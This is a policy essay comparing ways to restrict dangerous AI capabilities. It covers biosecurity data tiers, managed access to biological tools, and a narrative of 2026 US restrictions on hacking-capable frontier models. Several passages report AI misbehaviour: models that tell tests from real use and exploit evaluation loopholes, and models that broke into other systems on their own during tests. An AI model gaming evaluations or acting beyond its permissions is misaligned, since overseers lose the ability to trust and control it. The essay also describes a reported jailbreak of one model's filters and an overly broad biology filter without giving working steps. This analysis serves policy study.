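In *AI and biosecurity* (August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed a stronger control than the US order had imposed. A federal agency would test certain biological models before release and could require safety measures, such as keeping the weights private. The law would cover models trained with very large amounts of both computing power and biological data, with 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a possible threshold. It would also cover smaller models trained on especially sensitive data, such as new measurements of which genetic changes help a virus spread. Other models would be exempt, and officials would presume that even the models they tested should be open.

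Bloomfield and Pannu's group also expected the boundary to move. They thought a model that could run laboratory experiments by itself might need testing even without direct training on biological data, so they wanted regulators to have "sufficient, although not unlimited" flexibility to change the definition. A critic could fairly say the proposal builds in scope creep. The line between biological and general-purpose models was already blurred. One of the 20 biological models that had used the most computing power was a modified version of Llama, Meta's general-purpose language model.

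Their article also shows why a control on models alone might fail. The makers of Evo, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Within weeks of Evo's release, other scientists had fine-tuned the published weights on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. Leaving data out of an open-weight model does little if anyone else can get the data and train the model on it.

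*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling the data itself. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None, though data providers may monitor use |
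| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade diagnostic tests | Proof of identity, hardware security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computer system |
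| BDL-4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Screening in advance, inside a secure system with the closest monitoring |

BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would be kept in secure systems called trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and only results that pass a check can leave. OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records in England. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues say that BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which should remain unrestricted.

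Their evidence that data matters comes mostly from models trained without some viral data. ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus tests when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. When some of the authors fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

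Controlling new data is also fairly practical. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, has pointed out that much of the data future models will need does not exist yet. Producing it takes money and laboratory skill, and governments have some influence over where it goes. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the US government owns, partly funds or supports many of the databases that biological models depend on.

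### Checking the users of biological tools

NTI's own design grades tools instead of data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) assigns each tool to one of four risk levels, which determines who may download the whole model and who may use it on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it online |
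|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | A broad protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | A model that designs gene-therapy viruses to evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experimental data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

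To be identifiable and legitimate, a user would need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the developer might check their identity documents and publications. If access requires a specific project, the developer might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike those in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

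Some companies already do something similar. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

Carter and Butchello write that many biological tools add little to the risk, and they expect fewer tools at the top two levels than at the bottom two. Under their framework, though, only level 1 tools would remain free for anyone to download. The open versions of ESM3 and Evo 2 would probably belong at level 2 or higher. Anyone could use a level 2 tool online without a check, but they would have to identify themselves to run a private copy.

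### Does the reason for a data tier stop anywhere?

The reason for restricting BDL-4 data is that it could teach a model to make a virus worse than any known natural strain. This reason doesn't extend to wheat genomes or human enzymes, so BDL-4 does well on the first of the three tests, at least for now.

Whether the line can hold depends on whether a dangerous model needs functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it does, because they think cells are too complicated for anyone to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. But several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the tiers if models can generalise well enough from sequence data.

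Suppose a model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of designing dangerous variants after training on public sequences, and 80 after adding BDL-4 data. Restricting that data then halves the model's score. If a later model scores 75 from public sequences and 80 with the restricted data, the restriction achieves very little. The original reason for the restriction would now apply to ordinary viral sequences too, but thousands of laboratories already have them. Officials could tighten access to new sequences, which would increasingly hinder legitimate research, or stop relying on data controls and restrict the models instead.

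NTI's framework could be extended more directly to general-purpose models, because it treats a wide range of biological abilities as a risk factor. It covers only tools trained on biological data, but a chatbot that learned to design genomes would have the same dangerous ability and an even wider range of abilities overall. It would be hard to explain why a university has to check the users of its biological tool but the chatbot's owner does not have to check theirs.

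### When a general-purpose model wants the same data

A data tier handles this problem better than a threshold for biological models does. It applies no matter who wants the data, so a chatbot company would need the same approval as a university. No one would have to decide whether a model is "primarily" biological or whether it generates language.

The rule could still reach a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop researchers from taking a model's weights out of the secure system if the model had been trained on highly hazardous data. If a company added even a small BDL-4 dataset to a chatbot's training, the whole chatbot might have to stay inside. The company could easily avoid this by leaving the dataset out, since few of its customers want help with dangerous viruses. It could also train a separate biological model and let approved users reach it through the chatbot.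 So a data tier would be unlikely to become a general control on chatbots by this route.

Scientific papers are harder to deal with. If a paper reports that three mutations help a virus spread, a language model can learn this from the text without seeing the underlying data. Extending the tiers to such sentences would turn a control on datasets into a control on publication. Bloomfield and colleagues stress the importance of free expression and want the rules to specify quantities of data, which could exempt a paper with a few findings. But a model trained on thousands of papers might still learn some of what it would have learned from the dataset.

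### Who decides where a dataset belongs, and when a tier moves?

Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research policies for leaving too much to scientists' personal judgement of whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definition of BDL-4 begins with the same two words. They describe the tiers as preliminary and want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write more objective rules that name virus families, kinds of measurement and amounts of data. Until those rules exist, the tiers don't pass the second test, which is whether officials can tell which side of the line a case falls on.

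The lead scientist on a project would classify the data before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. The Board would regularly revisit the tiers. It would be separate from the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of US biological research, because a funder may be too close to the scientists it supports. But if Congress doesn't act, Bloomfield and colleagues want the Institutes to write the first version.

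An appeal can correct a mistaken classification, but whether anyone could challenge a decision to widen the tier would depend on the law that created the Board. The outbreak exemption loosens the restrictions, but its effect would outlast the outbreak. Once laboratories around the world have downloaded the data on a new virus, restoring the tier would protect only later measurements.

NTI's framework has no equivalent of the Board. Developers choose the risk levels themselves, and Carter and Butchello say there is no established best practice for this. Two universities could easily give similar tools different levels, and there are many tools to grade. Epoch AI's *Expanding Our Analysis of Biological AI Models* lists 1,196 models. The framework is also voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the resulting level can ignore it. Carter and Butchello want funders and governments to create incentives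 for adoption over time, so the framework might eventually become a condition of research grants without a vote in Congress.

### How much of the threat would these controls cover?

All the restricted tiers concern viruses. Under the framework's wording, data on anthrax bacteria or a new toxin would fall into BDL-0 and remain unrestricted. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent pandemics, since anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but it leaves out much of what people mean by biological weapons. Carter and Butchello's list of possible misuses, by contrast, includes toxins and harmful small molecules.

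Neither design would stop an ordinary chatbot from helping a novice with published methods. Their value is in keeping skilled attackers from designing something worse than nature has produced, though the data tiers don't restrict any existing data. So they pass the third test, coverage, only for someone who worries mainly about new pandemic viruses.

A law in any one country could also cover only some of the developers. Of the 59 publications on biological models surveyed in the 2024 article by Bloomfield and colleagues, 58 per cent had an author in the United States, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power. A US law would have reached most of the largest models, at least in 2024. Data crosses borders more easily, and the data tiers will work in the long run, according to the paper that proposed them, only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar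 rules.

### What researchers object to

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filters on requests and outputs suit biology badly, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. A filter might catch a known toxin but miss a new protein that does the same harm. This is a strong objection to filters but a weaker one to data tiers, which don't require anyone to judge individual designs. The paper proposes checking users instead of filtering, in three tiers modelled on the rules that make banks identify their customers, but a trained biologist with bad intentions may pass those checks.

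Checks would also turn away honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a tool and five intend harm. A check that stops four of the five but wrongly refuses 2 per cent of everyone else would turn away about 200 legitimate users. That may be justified for a tool that could help start a pandemic but not for one that predicts protein shapes. The people refused would often come from new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria and human reviewers. They add that online access can reach more people than a download, because many scientists lack the computers or skill to run the model themselves.

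Academic careers reward openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software. Most committees still wouldn't count a managed release as a contribution, and an academic laboratory would have to keep paying to host the tool. Many journals also require authors to publish their data and code. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting, and they would treat peer review and attempts to reproduce a result as legitimate reasons for access. These proposals would help more with hosting costs than with career incentives.

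Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers might fear losing funding or facing intimidation because of what they study. Foreign scientists might also avoid a platform run by the US government. An independent host could help with both problems, though a government could still demand the host's records.

Bloomfield and colleagues answer the general complaint about openness by arguing that their rules would probably be better than whatever officials improvise later. They also think data controls could help open-source developers. If the data that would make a harmless model dangerous stays out of reach, there is less reason to stop anyone from publishing the model. This could appeal to people who want AI to stay open, because they would get fewer restrictions on weights in exchange for restrictions on a small amount of new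 data. The value of that trade depends on how much an attacker can do with data that is already public. Evo 2 improved after training on human viruses, which suggests that ordinary sequences already give a model some of the capability an attacker would need.

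## What happened in 2026 when controls aimed at hacking ability reached general-purpose models?

Hacking, unlike virus design, has no specialised data or tools to restrict, so American companies and officials who tried to control it in 2026 had to restrict general-purpose models. In under three months, the restrictions expanded to cover everyone who used one company's best model, then narrowed again.

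### A model for selected defenders

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

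No law required the company to withhold the model. It was worried about one ability, but it withheld all the others too, including whatever the model could do for an accountant or a chemist.

Anthropic did not expect the advantage to last, so its aim was only to give defenders a head start. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and checking and patching them had become the slow part of the work. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, and thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need this kind of access.

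### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it.

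The order also created a category called "covered frontier model." Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and choose a threshold on it. The director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials. A developer may then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and to help it choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

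Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners. Many people took it to be a waiting period before public release. The order doesn't define the trusted partners or limit how long they may have the model to themselves, so a developer and the government could agree never to release it more widely. Just Security also argues that the leading developers could use the voluntary scheme to entrench their position, since they help to write the rules and smaller rivals don't.

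The order covered only hacking, but from the beginning it applied to entire models, because a high score on a hacking test puts the whole model in the covered category. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* criticizes the order for separating its work on hacking from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tested models for national security risks.

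Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security doubts that this conceded much, since the president couldn't lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorising it. The disclaimer also applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's extensive powers over exports.

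### One model under two names

Also on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. A week later it decided that its safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the hacking filters off. Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that passed certain requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the filters affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

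The two names in effect narrowed the April control from the whole model to some of its functions, and the public now had most of what the model could do.

In biology, though, Anthropic widened its restrictions for Fable 5. It had long blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, and it now blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. One reason was a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of viruses used in gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. If that result holds up, a general-purpose model can already replace a biological one for at least one job, although predicting whether a shell will assemble is far from designing a virus. Anthropic called the filter overly broad and said it hoped to narrow it soon.

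Anthropic also deliberately set the filters to block many hacking questions that were probably harmless. With this safety margin, someone who found a small gap would reach only harmless material. The main danger was a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Outside testers found none in over 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief session.

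### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order came in a letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, it switched both models off for everyone.

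In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Under those controls, showing restricted technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. The firm warned clients to look for software that sent requests to the models automatically, since a business might unknowingly let foreign staff use Fable 5.

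The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic says that Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If Anthropic's account is right, the directive withheld help that people could already get from other models.

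Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the Commerce Department has not published its side. Officials may have reasoned that a minor flaw found in three days suggested that larger ones would follow, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. But that reasoning is hard to limit to one product. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt nearly all new releases. By that argument, the directive fails the first of the three tests.

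The reported bypass also doesn't explain why the directive included Mythos 5. Anthropic already allowed Mythos 5's users to use the hacking functions, so a way around Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new. Officials may have worried about foreign partners having those functions at all, but that would be a second reason, which they didn't give.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with them since before the action against Anthropic.

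The preview began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that it included around 20 companies, all approved by the government. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* used milder wording, mentioning only trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording describes a form of notice, whereas waiting for officials to approve each customer is much closer to asking permission.

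OpenAI released three models in this way. Sol was the strongest, and the company described the mid-sized Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already widely available. An official who cared only about Mythos-like hacking would have had little reason to hold Terra back. But OpenAI reported that all three models did better on hacking tests when given more time to reason, and it may have preferred to launch them together. Still, the restriction again covered more than the hacking ability that had prompted it.

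OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders and others. It said complying was the fastest way to a broad release, which the government approved on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

### How the restrictions ended

Commerce relaxed the Anthropic directive in two steps. A letter of 26 June allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 switched off (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). That group included over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Officials seem to have trusted a list of known users more than a filter.

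They lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same start and end dates.

The terms are less certain. CyberScoop reports an agreement with the Commerce Department under which the models would return with new guardrails and filters against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, at the cost of interrupting more harmless programming work. It also lists what Anthropic promised the government, though it calls these promises commitments and not conditions:

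- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes someone beyond tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably have scored low on the first criterion if cheaper models could do the same things. Commerce could still have rejected that score, but an agreed scale would have given the two sides something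 more definite to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed.

Conditions mostly returned to what they had been on 11 June, but users now had a stricter filter, and the government had a promise of early access that covered anything relevant to national security, not just hacking. Higgs's ratchet predicts this kind of incomplete return.

### The August framework and its exemption

The executive order had called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. The administration finished one in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders know it mainly from press reports such as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies can submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not cover open models, and it includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release.

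An exemption like this is awkward in a rule about hacking. If a closed model needs a month of government testing because it can break into computer networks, an open-weight model with the same score seems to need it more, because its release can't be undone.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), by the independent researcher Burak Oktenli, gives the fullest defence of the exemption. He argues that the results of testing a closed model stay useful to officials because the developer keeps control of the model and its safeguards. People modify an open-weight model in thousands of ways after its release, so a test of the original may be out of date within days and still give users the impression that the government has approved the model. He says mandatory testing would turn into licensing that small companies can't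 afford, and would slow American open models to China's advantage. Oktenli adds that hospitals or power companies can run open models on their own machines without sending sensitive data to a supplier. He would scrutinise working systems instead, where a model has passwords, internet access and permission to act.

His point about modified copies is fair for safeguards but weaker for abilities. If the original model can take over a company network, the copies probably can too. Officials who had known this a month earlier could have warned the companies at risk. The order's framework wouldn't have let them block the release, so early testing of open models could have been a form of resilience. The cost to small developers is a better argument, but a threshold set at the frontier would exempt most of them.

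The exemption also helps foreign developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily, and that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Officials have considered other measures against Chinese models, including an advisory against using them and an export blacklist that would effectively cut off American access. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said that dispute was still under negotiation. The government could still restrict some of the open models that the framework exempts.

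### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, Adam Conner argues that the administration has created the licensing system it disclaimed. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the combination does: the government removed one company's models from the market, a competitor then released its own model only to approved customers, and officials later gave that competitor permission for a full launch. He says a program is not really voluntary when companies have seen what happens to those that refuse.

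A licensing system normally requires permission and penalises those who go ahead without it. According to accounts of Altman's memo, the GPT-5.6 release came close to requiring permission. There is less evidence of a penalty. Commerce acted against Anthropic after a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch. However, Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, the directive followed a refusal, and OpenAI would have been sensible to draw the lesson Conner describes. But OpenAI was already cooperating before the directive, so the threat can't be the only reason it agreed.

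Formal licensing would in some ways restrain the government more. Officials would have to publish criteria and a legal basis, and a company could challenge a refusal in court. Conner's harshest examples depend on the absence of these safeguards. He describes a hypothetical abuse in which one political party gets early access to a powerful model before an election, the other does not, and nobody outside the government knows why. He also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have taken it.

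If a developer declined to submit a closed model, released it anyway and nothing happened, the framework would look voluntary. But while the framework is secret, outsiders might never learn that a company had declined. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and that it was unclear which models it covers and whether companies that join may share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to AISI, a British body that had tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards.

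### The September Accord

On 29 September the president and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

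The monitoring covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems on their own. Several signatories had reported such break-ins during tests. The June order had mentioned only cyber capabilities, so official policy had expanded to new hazards within four months. But the Accord's provisions are much weaker than the order's, with no classified test, no access period and no role for the NSA. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

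In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation. The signatories said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. As of late October, Congress was considering a bill with similar requirements, and a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027.

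### By object, by person and by hazard

"Did the control widen?" has more than one answer, because different people widened different parts of it for different reasons.

| Kind of widening | Narrow form | Wide form | Position in late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| By object | Filters on some functions of Fable 5 (9 June) | The whole of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Filters again; voluntary government testing of whole closed models |
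| By person | Foreign nationals | All customers | Fable 5 back in general release since 1 July; strongest hacking functions for vetted users |
| By hazard | Hacking only, in the June order | Hacking, biology and chemistry, in the Accord | The Accord in place but voluntary |

The widening by object was the most serious. Fable 5's filters had affected fewer than one session in 20, while the directive stopped every session. It also followed the path that critics of narrow controls predict, when somebody got around a restriction on a function and the government responded by restricting the whole model. But Anthropic had already withheld a whole model in April, before there were any filters, so counting from then, the control narrowed, widened and narrowed again within three months.

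The restriction spread to American customers as well as foreign ones because Anthropic couldn't tell a customer's nationality from a login. Nationality is a clear legal category, so the boundary passed the second test on paper, but a boundary can still spread if the people who have to apply it can't see the relevant fact. The spread may also have shortened the directive's life, because it gave American customers a reason to complain.

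Anthropic widened its biology filter three days before the government acted, and for its own reasons, so biology was not simply the next step after hacking. Blocking most of biology was scope creep by the definition used here, since most of those questions have nothing to do with weapons, but it doesn't show that an official rule on hacking leads to one on biology. The Accord is better evidence of such a link, though a promise to monitor one's own models doesn't restrict anyone's access to them.

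### How the two predictions fared

Kapoor and Narayanan predicted a sequence of controls that starts with checks on users. Anthropic introduced such checks in April without a government request. Government controls reached a rival's service, OpenAI's preview, 80 days later. The predicted step in between, restricting open-weight models, did not happen, and in August the administration exempted those models in its framework.

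They also predicted well how extraordinary the measures would become. The directive had all three features they associated with extraordinary measures: it was precautionary, it fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, and it took effect at once with no public process. The directive and an order that disclaimed licensing came ten days apart.

It is harder to say that the narrow controls caused the broad one. By Volokh's reasoning, the test is how much Project Glasswing or the June order raised the likelihood of the directive. Glasswing alarmed officials mainly by revealing what Mythos Preview could do, and they would presumably have been at least as alarmed if Anthropic had put the model on general sale. The order's testing process didn't exist yet, and Commerce relied on export powers it already had. The best evidence of a causal link concerns the filters, because a leak in this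 narrow control gave officials a reason to impose a broad one. If Anthropic had never claimed that its filters made Fable 5 safe, officials might have left the model alone, or they might have banned it on the first day.

Advocates of nonproliferation were right that the hacking ability was in general-purpose models. No one found a separate hacking tool to restrict, and every measure of 2026 applied to general-purpose models. The arrangements that survived are close to part of what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted for closed models: filters, checks on users who need more access, and government testing. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills. No similar ban exists for hacking, so by their standards the coverage remains poor.

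How poor this evidence is depends on when open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, in which case the first to match Mythos Preview should appear between July 2026 and April 2027. Less than half of that period had passed by late October. The exemption may so far have done the government little harm, and officials who were relaxed about open models in August could feel differently after one is used to help shut down a hospital. Keeping the exemption even then would be much stronger evidence against the slope than anything that happened in 2026.

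### One episode, one country

The episode shows that officials may restrict general-purpose models even when companies filter out the dangerous parts, and that a government can retreat after extending a control from one function to a whole model.

This one case is very weak evidence of how often either outcome occurs. Suppose someone starts with no idea how likely a government is to reverse such a measure within a month, and so treats every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. Seeing one reversal should raise their estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but their 95 per cent range would still run from about 16 to 99 per cent. The GPT-5.6 preview adds less than a full second case, because the same officials were dealing with the same worry in the same fortnight.

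The circumstances were also unusual. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. A developer on better terms with the administration might have received a phone call instead of a directive. Anthropic had also just filed to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly and promise a lot. Outsiders cannot separate these influences from the concern about hacking because the government has published neither its evidence nor its framework.

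Only the United States could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world, because the company that runs it is American and subject to American export law. Other governments could ban the model at home, but they had no way to restore it. When Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, it went to a set of American organisations and not to the Glasswing partners outside the United States. Four days later the export controls were gone, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over when its foreign partners could have the model.

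## Which boundaries can be defended on principle?

Controls on biological data don't address hacking, and the American measures of 2026 restricted whole models because of one ability. There are at least six other places to draw the line. To compare them, suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a general-purpose model with strong biology skills. Training took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model scores 45 out of 100 on a virology test on which expert virologists average 40. The best model already available for download scores 42, and the best closed model scores 60 but has filters.

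These figures are hypothetical, but such a model is plausible. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

### Training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so officials could apply a compute threshold without running a test or judging anyone's intentions. The threshold would also quickly exempt most developers. Özcan and colleagues noted in mid-2025 that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight language models were about 400 times the size of others, and officials could tell without a virology test that the smallest are far from the frontier.

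But training compute doesn't measure what a model knows about biology. Two models can be trained with the same amount of compute even if one developer removed every virology paper from the training data and the other added more. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model on virology would do more than any other step to make it dangerous, but it might take only 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would raise the model's total by 0.025 per cent.

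A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of virology skill every year, a skill that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years. Even officials acting in good faith would have to cut the threshold by seven-eighths to keep covering that skill, and the lower threshold would also cover many models with no special ability in biology.

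Compute therefore passes the second test, because officials can tell which side of the line a model falls on, but does badly on the first, because the reason for the rule does not stop at the threshold. The hypothetical model would fall below the old American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but above the European one of 10<sup>25</sup>, and nothing about viruses explains the difference. Compute makes more sense as a way to decide which models to test. If a harmless model is tested by mistake, the developer loses some time and money, but nobody loses access to the model.

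### Measured capability

A rule could instead apply to any model that reaches a certain score on a test of the dangerous ability. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind, a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills. Of the rules on models themselves, this kind most closely matches the reason for control, because people fear these models for what they can do.

Part of the difficulty is chance. If the virology test has 100 independent questions and the pass mark is the experts' score of 40 per cent, a model whose true ability is 45 per cent would score below the pass mark about 13 per cent of the time. A test with 1,000 questions would nearly eliminate that error.

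Other errors are harder to remove. A model may score 45 when asked directly and 55 with better tools or after a week of fine-tuning. Testers can examine a closed model in the form customers will use, but with an open-weight model they have to guess what its most skilled user will turn it into. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

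A model might also score well on questions about growing viruses without enabling anyone to grow one. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that testing the risk from end to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of where a model might help.

Someone then has to choose the pass mark. Setting it at "expert level" still leaves a choice, because experts' scores depend on which experts take the test and how long they get. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had at most half an hour for each question and might have scored higher with a day. Nothing in particular changes when a model reaches the experts' average, either. Two officials could agree on every test result and still argue for different pass marks, such as 30 for one who worries mainly about pandemics and 60 for one who worries about losing the market for open models to China.

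A capability rule therefore targets the right hazard but doesn't determine how much of it is acceptable. With the pass mark at 40, the rule would stop the developer from publishing the hypothetical model, so the model's capabilities outside biology would be withheld too.

### Marginal risk

People could already download a model that scores 42, so one might ask how much harm another three points would add. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk of misuse from an open model compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They recommend six steps for assessing it.

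1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here, it might be a trained biologist who wants to make a known virus spread more easily.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. The biologist already has textbooks and search engines.
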